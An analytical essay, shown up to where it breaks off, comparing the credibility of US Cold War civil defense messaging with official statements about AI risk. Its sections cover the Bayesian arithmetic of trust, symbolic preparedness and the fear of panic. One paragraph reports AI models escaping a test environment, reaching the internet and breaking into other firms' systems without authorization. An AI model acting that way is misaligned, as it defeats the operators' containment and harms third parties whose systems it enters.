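# Civil Defense's Loss of Credibility and What It Implies for Official Messaging about AI Risk

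## What civil defense promised, and the question it raises about AI

Civil defense means government programs to protect civilians from military attack. The American version ran from 1950 into the 1980s and dealt mainly with nuclear attack. Throughout, federal officials used booklets, films and drills to tell citizens that a prepared household could survive a nuclear war. Many people came to hear this as false comfort, and Bert the Turtle, the cartoon character who taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover", is now remembered mostly as a joke.

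Governments and AI companies now issue statements about AI risk, and some amount to assurances that someone has the risks under control. If critics or events discredit these assurances, people might also dismiss a later warning that is correct. This worry rests on a familiar account of civil defense, in which officials lied, the public found out and the program collapsed. That account may be partly wrong, and even if it is right, AI may be too different for the history to repeat.

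### Civil defense from 1950 to the 1980s

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman soon signed legislation setting up the Federal Civil Defense Administration. According to a timeline in Origins, a history publication of Ohio State University, the agency offered guidance and coordination but left most responsibility to states and cities. The best-known early message was *Survival under atomic attack* (1950), a 32-page booklet by the National Security Resources Board, a planning office under the president. The government sold it for ten cents. In January 1952 officials introduced Bert the Turtle, first in a comic book and then in the film *Duck and Cover*, to teach children to shield themselves when they saw the flash of a bomb.

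The United States detonated a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, in November 1952. In March 1954, its Castle Bravo test released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT and spread fallout, the radioactive debris of an explosion, over 7,000 square miles of ocean. As the weapons changed, officials moved from telling people to duck to planning to evacuate cities, until missiles that could arrive within 30 minutes left too little time to evacuate.

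In July 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to fund public fallout shelters, and his administration set out to find and stock 50 million shelter spaces by December 1962. Congress funded the start of the effort but never again gave it enough money. In the late 1970s and early 1980s planners fell back on crisis relocation, under which residents of likely target areas would drive to rural host areas before an attack. By then emergency management, which prepares for floods and tornadoes as much as for bombs, was replacing civil defense. The Nixon administration had renamed the responsible agency in 1972, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over in 1979.

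Origins concludes that civil defense "ultimately failed to provide a credible means" of protecting civilians. *The Forgotten Lessons of Civil Defense for the Homeland Security Era* (*Journal of Policy History*, 2014) partly defends the program, arguing that civil defenders trained volunteers, organized local associations, taught fire and flood safety and engaged the public more than homeland security programs do today. These assessments are compatible, since a program can fail to protect people from hydrogen bombs and still succeed in getting neighbors to learn first aid.

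### What AI risk means, and who speaks about it

AI risk here means three kinds of harm. The first is deliberate misuse. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks and government agencies. The second is loss of human control, in which a system acts outside the limits its operators set. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm. The third is a large accident, in which software fails everywhere at once and disrupts something important that depends on it, such as a payment network or a hospital. This can happen even if nobody misuses the software and it stays within its operators' limits.

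George Franco, a retired US Army officer, recounts the first two cases in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). His account also shows who speaks publicly about AI risk. Governments speak through presidents, ministers and technical bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary 30-day government review of the most advanced models before release. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, speak at least as much. They publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and how they will respond to finding them, and system cards, which report a particular model's test results and the developer's own judgment of its risks. The companies whose reassurances are in question are also a main source of bad news about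 AI. After OpenAI's disclosure, for example, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered other organizations' systems without authorization three times.

### Reassurance, candor and the terms between them

Reassurance is an official statement meant to lower worry about a danger. The Office of Civil Defense's *Ten for Survival* (1959), for example, tells readers that if nuclear weapons strike the country, "you can protect yourself", provided you have learned how. Reassurance is not wrong in itself. People overestimate some dangers, and an official who knows this should tell them.

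False reassurance means claiming more safety than the speaker's evidence supports, whether or not the speaker means to deceive. If a water official announces that the tap water is safe before the laboratory has sent back the results, that is false reassurance, even if the official sincerely believes it and the water turns out to be fine. An official who relied on clean results that were wrong because of a laboratory mistake would not be giving false reassurance.

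Candor means saying what is known, what is not known and what could go wrong, including what embarrasses the speaker. A candid message can also reassure. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, which ran federal civil defense from 1958, began a booklet on fallout shelters by warning that blast, heat and initial radiation "could kill millions" near the explosions. A few lines later, the booklet said that most of the people farther away, whom fallout would threaten, "could be saved".

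Symbolic preparedness means plans, drills or institutions that signal control over a danger but can do little to reduce it. When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, most designated public shelters still had no supplies. Officials sped up the stocking, but they also lowered the protection standard so that more spaces would qualify. Even an unstocked basement blocks some radiation, so whether a shelter counts as symbolic is a matter of degree.

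A reassurance is discredited when argument or events lead the public to think it was wrong, even if it was well founded. Credibility is how much an audience lets a source's statements change its beliefs. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not arrive, the opposite error to false reassurance.

### Three questions that the usual story runs together

"Civil defense collapsed because it lied" sounds like one claim. It contains at least two, and the application to AI adds another:

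1. Did officials claim more than they knew?
2. Did the public stop believing them?
3. Did disbelief carry over to later warnings?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Officials might have overclaimed for years and still been believed, or been fairly careful and lost the public's trust anyway. People might have dismissed the shelter program and still run for the basement when a tornado siren sounded. The questions also need different evidence. Documents can show what officials knew, but only surveys and observed behavior can show what citizens believed. Finding out whether disbelief in one message causes disbelief in the next calls for experiments or something close to them.

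The word "collapsed" also needs care, because a program can end for reasons unrelated to whether the public believed in it. Congress balked at the cost of shelters under Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy. Missiles made one plan obsolete within a few years of its adoption. After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, fallout faded from public discussion, and interest in shelters faded with it. Lost credibility may still have been a cause, but the decline of the budget can't by itself prove it.

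### Four questions to ask of an official statement

Deciding whether a statement was false reassurance is easy to do badly with hindsight. The same four questions, put to every statement, make it harder to cheat:

1. What did the speaker claim?
2. What did the speaker know at the time?
3. Did the claim state its conditions?
4. Could an outsider check it?

In February 1951 the city of Boston reprinted the 1950 booklet for its residents, and that edition, the National Security Resources Board's *Survival Under Atomic Attack* (1951), makes a good trial. The headline claim was "You can survive". Behind it the Board gave odds for a single bomb bursting in the air without warning:

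| Distance from the center of the explosion | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|
| Under half a mile | about 90 in 100 |
| Half a mile to 1 mile | 50 in 100 |
| 1 to 1½ miles | 15 in 100 |
| 1½ to 2 miles | 2 or 3 in 100 |
| Beyond 2 miles | practically none |

These numbers are not reassuring, since they imply about 21 deaths in every 100 people if a population were spread evenly over the two-mile circle, and more if the bomb fell on a crowded center. To support them, the Board said that slightly over half of the people a mile from the explosion in Hiroshima were still alive, and almost 70 percent in Nagasaki.

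The Board stated the conditions on its claims more carefully than its reputation suggests. It said that the estimates held for "modern atomic bombs exploded without warning", and a footnote explained that "modern" referred to a standard bomb in a government handbook of June 1950. It also said that explosions on the ground or under water would leave lingering radioactivity. But it did not qualify its assurance that the Japanese survivors "are not riddled with cancer", even though it was writing about five years after the bombings and cancers can take decades to appear.

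The handbook also helps with outside checking, since a physicist could compare the booklet's blast distances with a published source. The casualty figures from Japan were harder for a private citizen to verify. Ten years later the Department of Defense went further in the foreword to *Fallout Protection* (1961). The secretary of defense told readers that "independent scientific authority" had verified the facts, and he separated those facts from the case for the shelter program, on which "judgments may differ". An appeal to unnamed experts is a weak check, but he was candid in separating the facts from the case for the program.

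It is hard to establish what the Board knew, and this matters most for its passage on bigger bombs. The Board warned readers against "loose talk of imaginary weapons a hundred or a thousand times as powerful", and added that a bomb 100 times as powerful would reach only a little more than 4½ times as far. That figure is correct, because the distance $R$ that blast damage reaches grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power $W$, so $R \propto W^{1/3}$, and the cube root of 100 is about 4.6. But the Board gave readers the increase in distance rather than the increase in area, which matters more for how many people are in danger. Area grows with the square of distance, so 4.6 times the reach means about 21 times the area.

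Castle Bravo, in 1954, was about 750 times as powerful as a 20,000-ton bomb of the Hiroshima class. Under the Board's own rule, that increase would extend the radius of heavy damage from two miles to 18, not counting fallout. Calling such a weapon "imaginary" was literally accurate in 1950, because nobody had built one. But Truman had already authorized research on thermonuclear weapons, and the Board mentioned hydrogen bombs by name. On this evidence, the odds for a 1950 bomb look like a defensible estimate with stated conditions, while the dismissal of larger bombs looks like false reassurance. Evidence of what the Board's staff privately expected could make this assessment more or less favorable.

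### Who has drawn nuclear lessons for AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. A typical lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and some scholars in the review infer that rivals will reject AI agreements with the same flaw.

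Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can be useful without being close. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, that is also useful to know.

Her four areas do not include civil defense or what governments told their own citizens. This may be partly because of her search terms, which include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A search for those terms could miss an article about shelter booklets. She also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance.

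The critics have also mostly argued about control of the technology. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the differences outweigh the similarities. A handful of states build nuclear weapons, but in 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Nuclear fuel for power stations differs from bomb material, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can do much to stop it spreading. These are strong objections to copying nuclear arms control, but they have little force against a comparison of public messages, which doesn't depend on anyone being able to control AI.

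Two of their other points are persuasive. Private companies lead AI development, so many of the people offering reassurance have a product to sell, which civil defense officials did not. AI also has not yet caused mass deaths. After Hiroshima, Americans knew that atomic bombs killed people, and the dispute was about whether civil defense would protect them. People still dispute whether AI is dangerous, so anyone warning about it has to overcome that doubt before past reassurances matter.

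Events may also test reassurances about AI differently from those about civil defense. The United States never suffered a nuclear attack, so civil defense lost credibility without visibly failing in one. AI developers, by contrast, have already had to report incidents. But a second critical article, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*, suggests that AI may resemble the slow, cascading disruption of a nuclear winter more than a sudden nuclear strike. If so, some reassurances about AI could be wrong for years without any single event exposing them.

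The literature appears to contain no direct comparison of official messages about AI with civil defense. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) approaches the subject from engineering. It starts from the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, that the level of risk a society will accept depends on public attitudes and values. The paper argues that no such accepted level exists for AI, so developers can use the language of safety for thresholds that nobody can verify, and display only "a veneer of safety". This is close to a charge of symbolic preparedness, but the paper's comparison is with nuclear and defense safety standards, and it doesn't examine how citizens respond.

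In a Small Wars Journal essay, Franco argues that the United States should rebuild civil defense for an age of AI-enabled attacks, with volunteer training, local stockpiles, household supplies, pamphlets, and public media campaigns. He mentions fallout shelters once, as something the country explored at the start of the nuclear age. He does not ask whether Americans believed the civil defense pamphlets they received then.

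## Theory: how a discredited reassurance could weaken a later warning

While destroying its stockpile of chemical weapons, the US Army said that none of the chemicals could escape into the environment. Mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin both escaped. After the accidents, Army representatives said that the surrounding communities had been in no danger. In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) reports that University of Arizona researchers found many people who did not trust the Army's promises. He worries that people may not trust what the Army says in a real mustard gas emergency.

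The worry about AI follows the same reasoning, which has a gap. People who think the Army always says things are fine have good reason to ignore its reassurances, but it's much less clear that they should ignore its warnings. A warning from people who hate giving warnings might even deserve extra attention. Whether the Army's record should weaken its next warning depends on what people think went wrong the first time.

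### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for how far evidence should change a belief, can show how much an audience should believe a warning from a source whose earlier reassurance proved false. Suppose an official source either warns of a danger or says "safe". Before each statement, the audience thinks there is a 10% chance of danger. It also thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is careful and a 30% chance that it is some worse kind. A careful source warns 90% of the time when there is danger and 10% of the time when there is none. The source says "safe", and the danger arrives. Later, the source warns of a different danger.

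**Case A: the worse source is careless.** It speaks without regard to the truth and warns 30% of the time whatever the facts. Start with an audience that has seen no failure. It works out how likely a warning is in each state of the world by averaging over the two kinds of source:

$$P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger}) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.72$$

$$P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger}) = 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.16$$

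Combining these with the 10% starting belief gives

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.72}{0.1 \times 0.72 + 0.9 \times 0.16} = \frac{0.072}{0.216} \approx 33\%$$

Now add the failure. When there is danger, a careful source says "safe" only 10% of the time, and a careless one says it 70% of the time. So the mistake is evidence of carelessness:

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{wrong "safe"}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.07}{0.28} = 25\%$$

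With 25% and 75% in place of 70% and 30%, the chance of a warning becomes 0.45 if there is danger and 0.25 if there isn't. Belief in danger after the later warning is then $0.045 / 0.27 \approx 17\%$, half what it would have been without the one wrong reassurance.

**In Case B, the worse source is biased toward calm.** It warns only 5% of the time when there is danger and 0.5% of the time when there is none. With no earlier failure, the chance of a warning is 0.645 if there is danger and 0.0715 if there is none, and a warning raises belief in danger to about 50%. After the failure, the chance that the source is careful drops to $0.07 / 0.355 \approx 20\%$, which is lower than in Case A. The chances of a warning also drop, to about 0.218 and 0.0237, but a later warning still raises belief in danger to about 50%.

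The force of a warning depends on how often the source warns when there is danger, divided by how often it warns when there is none. This ratio is 9 for the careful source, 10 for the calm one and 1 for the careless one. The calm source's ratio is high because, although it rarely warns, it almost never warns when there is no danger. If an audience comes to see a source as biased toward calm rather than careful, the source's warnings should therefore carry about as much force as before.

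| | Case A: careless | Case B: biased toward calm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the source is careful, before and after the failure | 70%, then 25% | 70%, then 20% |
| Belief in danger after a warning | 33%, then 17% | 50%, then 50% |
| Belief in danger after another "safe" | 4%, then 8% | 4%, then 8% |

The bottom row shows that, in both cases, hearing "safe" lowered people's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 4% before the failure but hardly changed it afterward.

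People who conclude from a discredited reassurance that officials say whatever suits them should discount later warnings as well as reassurances, but people who conclude that officials always play dangers down should discount only the reassurances. Trust is low in both cases, so a survey showing low trust in a source isn't enough to predict how people would take its next warning.

The example simplifies real situations. Case B depends on the calm source keeping its 10-to-1 ratio, and the result would move toward Case A if that source sometimes raised an alarm for political reasons. The audience in the example also sees plainly that the danger arrived. Where critics discredit a message by argument alone, as with civil defense, someone only half persuaded by them should revise their opinion of the source by less. The example also doesn't address whether people who believe a warning will act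 on it.

Case B also involves a second harm, unrelated to disbelief. If the source really is biased toward calm, it gives no warning in 95 of every 100 cases of real danger.

### Why lost trust is slow to return

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He called this the asymmetry principle and gave several reasons for it. Events that destroy trust are easier to notice, because a reactor accident has a date and a place, while a day of normal operation goes unreported. Even when people notice both kinds of event, the bad one affects their trust more. They also tend to find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people avoid a source they distrust, and so miss whatever might have changed their minds, and they interpret its ambiguous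 actions in the worst light.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the arithmetic above and needs no psychological explanation. In Case A, a correct reassurance raises the chance that the source is careful from 70% to only 75%, because a careless source would probably have said the same thing. A wrong reassurance lowers it to 25%. The source would then need eight correct reassurances in a row, or two correct warnings, to bring it back above 70%.

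In Case B, correct reassurances don't repair trust at all. A source biased toward calm says "safe" in safe times more often than a careful source does (99.5% against 90%), so each correct reassurance is slight evidence of bias. A single correct warning, however, raises the probability that the source is careful from 20% to 82%. An agency with a reputation for playing down danger therefore has to give correct warnings to regain trust.

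The asymmetry principle, that a bad event outweighs a good one of the same size, has a weakness as a general law because it isn't obvious what makes a clean inspection the same size as an accident. Existing opinions also matter. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) and *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) both test the asymmetry alongside the trust or beliefs that people already hold.

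### Plans as reassurance

Officials also reassure people by having a plan. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 1999) calls plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle "fantasy documents". Oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the sea. Regulators tried to convince people that everyone could leave crowded Long Island after a nuclear power plant accident. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war covered lines of command, replacements for dead managers and transport. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters, pay bills or read the mail.

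In the publisher's summary of the book, such plans "have no chance to succeed" but serve as symbols of control, order and stability. This is symbolic preparedness in its purest form. Most plans are less hopeless than the postal one, though, so it helps to have a way of telling a working plan from a symbolic one. The sociologist Mauro Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, brings out three things on which Clarke's argument turns, and they work well as tests:

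1. **Experience.** Has anyone dealt with this kind of event often enough to learn from it?
2. **Technique.** Do methods exist that work on the scale the plan assumes? Companies know how to build and run huge tankers, but their methods for cleaning up after one were still primitive.
3. **Likeness.** If the planners borrowed from a familiar disaster, does the new one really resemble it? Electric utilities deal with storms all the time, and they used their storm plans as blueprints for nuclear accidents.

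Likeness is the most useful of these because it shows how a symbolic plan can look expert. Planners who may be very good at floods write about nuclear war in the same vocabulary, with the same charts, and their ignorance about an unprecedented event starts to look like a risk that someone has measured and accepted. The Long Island evacuation plan had a similar weakness. Moving that many people would take a long time even if they all cooperated, and the planners couldn't assume that emergency workers would stay at their posts while their own families were in danger.

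Experience is the hardest test to pass, since every plan for a new danger fails it. Crisis relocation would fail it, and a safety framework for an AI system more capable than any yet built would also struggle to pass. Failing it is a reason to ask for evidence, such as a realistic trial of part of the plan, but it doesn't prove that the plan is worthless. Clarke discusses several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

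A false reassurance can come about without anybody telling a lie. In Clarke's explanation, regulators, courts, local governments, protest groups and the press all put pressure on an organization, and the plan comes out of the conflict between them. A regulator who requires an evacuation plan will get one, even if nobody can evacuate the area. The plan may also reassure the people who write it. Brown and Eriksson (2008) point out in *A plan for (certain) failure* that emergency plans reassure the organizations that hold them as well as policy makers and the public.

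It is not settled whether symbolic plans do harm, and Guillén's main complaint is that Clarke wavers on the question. In some places Clarke seems to think that organizations file their fantasy documents and carry on as before. Toward the end he argues that the plans make organizations less vigilant and less inclined to learn, and that prevention can suffer when staff believe they could handle a failure. Guillén suspects that the second view is right but finds the support for it thin. If it is right, a symbolic plan can do damage before the public loses faith, because the people whose job is to raise the alarm think there is less danger.

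### The fear of panic

One reason officials give for taking the risk of reassuring people on weak evidence is that the truth would cause panic. Clarke cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. They were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Before the year 2000, when many people expected old software to misread the new date and fail, John Koskinen, who led the federal response, came to worry more about overreaction than about software failures.

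More recent cases have gone worse. According to Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021), officials in Wuhan suppressed doctors' and virologists' early warnings of a new respiratory illness because they feared how ordinary citizens would react. In his column *Fear of Fear* (2003), the risk communication adviser Peter Sandman uses the term "panic panic" for the panicky feeling officials get when they wrongly judge that the public is about to panic. A note added to the column in January 2005 gives a deadly example, in which officials and experts who knew that the 2004 Southeast Asian tsunami might be coming decided against a warning for fear of panic.

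Disaster researchers mostly think this fear of panic is mistaken. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey studied German and Japanese cities that had suffered firestorms and atomic attack, and found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could recall only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. In most disasters, people are terrified but still behave well and help those near them, including strangers.

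The 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people, is the most telling of Clarke's cases. About 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room when the staff told them to leave, and most filed calmly toward two side exits. There was some screaming and pushing once smoke and flames came in, but Clarke thinks panic probably caused none of the deaths. He thinks more people would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner, so an official who tried to keep the room calm would have been addressing the wrong problem.

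Clarke admits that nobody has done a full survey of disasters, so there are no statistics to show that panic is rare. He also defines panic narrowly, as *excessive* fear that leads to *injudicious* acts, so running from a collapsing tower doesn't count, and neither does most of what survivors themselves call panic. A later paper, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke 2003), limits the claim that panic is rare to "at least in the United States". In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that elites fear panic, cause it and sometimes panic themselves, but they call this argument "evocative, not definitive".

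The research also doesn't refute some official fears. In 1999 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money from the banks. A run can make a bank fail without anyone panicking in Clarke's sense, because emptying your account may be sensible if your neighbors are emptying theirs. The disaster studies are good evidence that telling people the truth in a burning building or a bombed city won't make them trample each other, but they provide much less evidence about dangers that grow when many people each take a reasonable precaution.

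### Sandman's advice, and the case for reassuring people

Sandman separates three jobs: alerting apathetic people to serious risks, reassuring upset people about small ones, and guiding upset people through serious ones. He accepts reassurance for small risks, but complains that officials keep offering it when they should be alerting or guiding people. In a column in the American Industrial Hygiene Association's collection *Avoiding Failures in Risk Communications*, he argues that reassurance is wrong in a real emergency because people need their concern to make them act. The supper club fire illustrates his point.

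He thinks the habit is nearly universal, and his favorite example involves no bad faith. In a piece in AIHA's *Alerting and Reassuring*, he writes that vaccination staff try to be conscientious about side effects, but they believe in the vaccine, "and it shows". They say too little about what could go wrong.

Sandman's practical advice, much of it developed with his wife and colleague Jody Lanard, includes acknowledging uncertainty and putting the reassuring part of a message in a subordinate clause. An official might say, "Although the first samples were clean, we are still testing, so boil your water until we finish." Listeners learn that the first samples were clean, but they also know that the question is still open. If later samples are bad, the official has nothing to take back. Officials have had access to such advice for a long time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention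 included his essay *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (Sandman, 2003) on a training CD-ROM.

More controversially, he advises officials to err on the alarming side. The usual reason, given in NWCPHP's public health training page *Don't Over Reassure*, is that people more readily forgive an early estimate of deaths or damage if it later goes down than if it goes up.

The best argument against this advice is that reassurance is often true. In the worked example, there is no danger nine times out of ten, and when a source that everyone knows to be careful says "safe", belief in danger falls from 10% to about 1%. An official who withholds such a reassurance, or hedges it until it tells people little, leaves them worrying needlessly.

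Needless worry also does harm, because frightened people may turn to something more dangerous than what they feared. Sandman, for example, has accused the public health establishment of being so dishonestly alarmist about vaping that it risks scaring people into smoking instead.

Erring toward alarm can also weaken the warnings it is meant to protect, much as erring toward calm can weaken reassurances. Suppose a source warns 95% of the time when there is danger and 50% of the time when there is none. It rarely misses a danger, but its warning raises belief in danger from 10% to only 17%, the same level at which the careless source in Case A left its audience after a failure.

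Sandman's advice is therefore safest once everyone agrees that a disaster is under way and the question is how bad it is. Starting with a high death toll and later lowering it does an official little harm. The advice is riskier for deciding whether to announce a danger at all, because each mistake is then a false alarm, and most of the time there is no danger to announce.

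## What civil defense officials claimed and what they knew

Civil defense officials made three promises that people still hold against them. In 1950–52 they said citizens could live through an atomic bomb. In 1961 they said a home shelter would protect a family from fallout. In the late 1970s and early 1980s they said Americans could leave the cities before a war began. Both the weapons and what officials knew about them changed a great deal over those thirty years, so each promise should be judged by the evidence of its time.

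### Ducking, covering and the size of the bomb

"Duck and cover" is good advice for someone far enough from a nuclear explosion. The flash arrives at once, but the blast wave takes 7 to 10 seconds to reach a person two miles away. Many people spend those seconds at a window, looking for the source of the light, and are still there when the blast shatters the glass. When a munitions ship blew up in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917, window glass blinded about 200 people. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher who saw the flash told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. None of them was cut, but she stayed standing, and the glass severed a tendon in her arm.

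Close to the explosion a desk makes almost no difference, and how far "close" extends depends on the bomb. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, meaning that it released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. Castle Bravo, at 15 megatons, had a thousand times as much. The cube-root rule gives the ratio of their blast radii:

$$\frac{R_{\text{Bravo}}}{R_{\text{Hiroshima}}} = \left(\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{15{,}000}\right)^{1/3} = 1000^{1/3} = 10$$

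Ten times the radius means 100 times the area. Applied to the odds that the government gave its readers in 1950, the rule produces this:

| Chance of being killed | Hiroshima-size bomb | Bravo-size bomb |
|---|---|---|
| about 90 in 100 | under half a mile | under 5 miles |
| 50 in 100 | half a mile to 1 mile | 5 to 10 miles |
| 15 in 100 | 1 to 1½ miles | 10 to 15 miles |
| 2 or 3 in 100 | 1½ to 2 miles | 15 to 20 miles |
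| practically none | beyond 2 miles | beyond 20 miles |

The right-hand column is a rough guide because the cube-root rule applies only to blast. In perfectly clear air, the distance the heat reaches grows with the square root of the yield, so it would increase by a factor of about 32 instead of 10, though haze reduces this. Fallout follows the wind and has no fixed radius.

A family four miles from the center of a city had little to fear from the first bomb, but the second would probably have killed them. Ducking never became useless, because the ring in which it helps grows with the bomb. But that ring also moved outward, past the suburbs, and the same advice became misleading for most city schoolchildren, who were now too close to the blast for a desk to save them.

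The old booklets now seem funny only to readers who have hydrogen bombs in mind. Arms Control Wonk's *Survival Secrets for Atomic Attacks* (2006), for example, mocks the 1950 assurance that an explosion would cause practically no deaths beyond two miles.

### What officials knew in 1950–52

The National Security Resources Board, under the heading *You can survive*, told readers that they could live through an atomic raid without a Geiger counter, protective clothing or special training. It added that not even hydrogen bombs could "kill us all by mysterious radiation". Blanchard (1986) writes in *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* that until the Bravo hydrogen bomb test four years later, people thought fallout was a concern only near the explosion, and not deadly even there. If so, the Board's confidence about radiation was probably an honest mistake.

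The Board tied its odds to a particular bomb, but its instructions are harder to defend because they also depended on conditions it did not mention. In *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, the sociologist Guy Oakes (1993) points to the advice to wash off radioactive dirt in the shower. The shower works only if the power plant is standing, the roads are open, and the plant's workers are alive and willing to leave their families. Oakes concludes that civil defense was either impossible or unnecessary, since it relied on the social order it was supposed to save.

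Oakes's argument is too simple, because a society can be partly wrecked. If a few bombs had hit a few cities in 1951, most American waterworks would have kept running, and the advice to shower could have helped people at the edge of the damage. The argument gets stronger as the number and size of the bombs increase, and both had increased a lot by the mid-1950s.

In 1952, university and industry researchers finished Project East River, a civil defense study for the government. They warned officials that an attack would do much more damage than was realized by the public "or even by many responsible government officials". That same year, the Federal Civil Defense Administration sent three truck convoys around the country with films, models and dioramas of atomic attack. The advertisements promised to show Americans how to "beat the bomb", and 1.1 million people came.

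The contrast looks less damning given that the researchers also thought a permanent civil defense system could solve the problem, and that the agency tried to get one. Its first budget request was for $403 million, including $250 million to begin a national shelter program. Congress approved $31.75 million. Blanchard reports that the agency's witnesses could not say what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save, which weakened its case. Still, the size of the request suggests that officials did not think civil defense was a sham.

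Early civil defense officials probably believed that Americans could survive if they had shelters and training, but their publicity left out that condition. They have less of an excuse after the first hydrogen bomb test in November 1952. The government released only some information about the new weapons, and released it slowly, so an outside physicist could no longer check the claims as easily as in 1950. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, lists "excessive secrecy" about nuclear weapons and fallout among the reasons that civil defense made so little progress.

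### What Eisenhower concluded in private

The best evidence that officials promised what they did not believe comes from 1955. Starting in 1954, the civil defense agency rehearsed a nuclear war every summer in a national exercise called Operation Alert. The planners of the June 1955 exercise assumed 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. President Eisenhower, his Cabinet and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 undisclosed sites. The White House put reporters in an office building in Richmond, Virginia, and gave them their news there. Broadcasters, who helped with the planning, suggested that live pictures of the government at work would be "most reassuring to the American people".

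Eisenhower was not reassured. According to Cabinet minutes Oakes found, he said on June 17 that "All the ordinary processes by which we run this country will simply not work" and that survivors would have to live in something like one big, regimented camp. In January 1956 he wrote in his diary about a secret report on a hypothetical war beginning that July. About 65 percent of the population would need medical care, and most of them would not get it. The size of the Soviet stockpile would limit the damage far more than American defenses would, and a month's warning would hardly help. He wrote that recovery would be "a business of digging ourselves out of ashes".

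The exercise took place again in July 1956. In Canton, Ohio, a hospital evacuated its staff and 270 mock patients, played by Boy Scouts, Girl Scouts and members of a Jewish service organization, in 45 minutes. The local civil defense director was amazed at how smoothly it went.

This meets the definition of false reassurance better than anything in the 1950 booklet. The administration told the public that an attack was manageable while acknowledging internally that it was not. Oakes goes further and says that Eisenhower had recognized civil defense as worthless, but the quotations he provides don't quite support this. Eisenhower also told the Cabinet that the great problem would be to mobilize "what is left of 165 million people" and win the war, so he expected many survivors. The exercises were meant to show that these survivors would return to something like normal life, which he no longer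 believed.

But in 1957 a panel of Eisenhower's own science advisers, the Gaither Committee, recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters and estimated that the shelters would save nearly half of the people who would otherwise become casualties. Eisenhower turned the program down because it would have upset his budget and he was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union. These were respectable reasons, but his decision meant that federal officials kept telling citizens they could survive with adequate shelter while the president declined to pay for it.

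### The shelter campaign of 1961

President Kennedy was at first candid about the limits of civil defense. On May 25, 1961, he told Congress that it could not be cheap, could not promise protection from blast and could not deter an attack. He justified it as insurance against an accident, a miscalculation or an irrational enemy. He also said many earlier plans had been unrealistic.

Two months later, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy's tone had changed. *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (Kennedy, 1961) opened with the Soviet leader's "grim warnings about the future of the world". *President Kennedy talks to Americans about the need for bomb shelters* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2010) recounts his promise to stock public shelters with "minimal essentials for survival". He also hoped to let every citizen know what steps to take "without delay". Congress approved his full request of $207.6 million, which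 it had not done for a civil defense request since the Second World War. Many listeners took the speech to mean that they should start digging shelters.

American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980) collects the claims that followed:

- Federal spokesmen said on September 2 that even if a 100-megaton bomb fell, people in a home shelter 12 miles away would have "an excellent chance".
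- Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that 90 to 95 percent of the population could survive.
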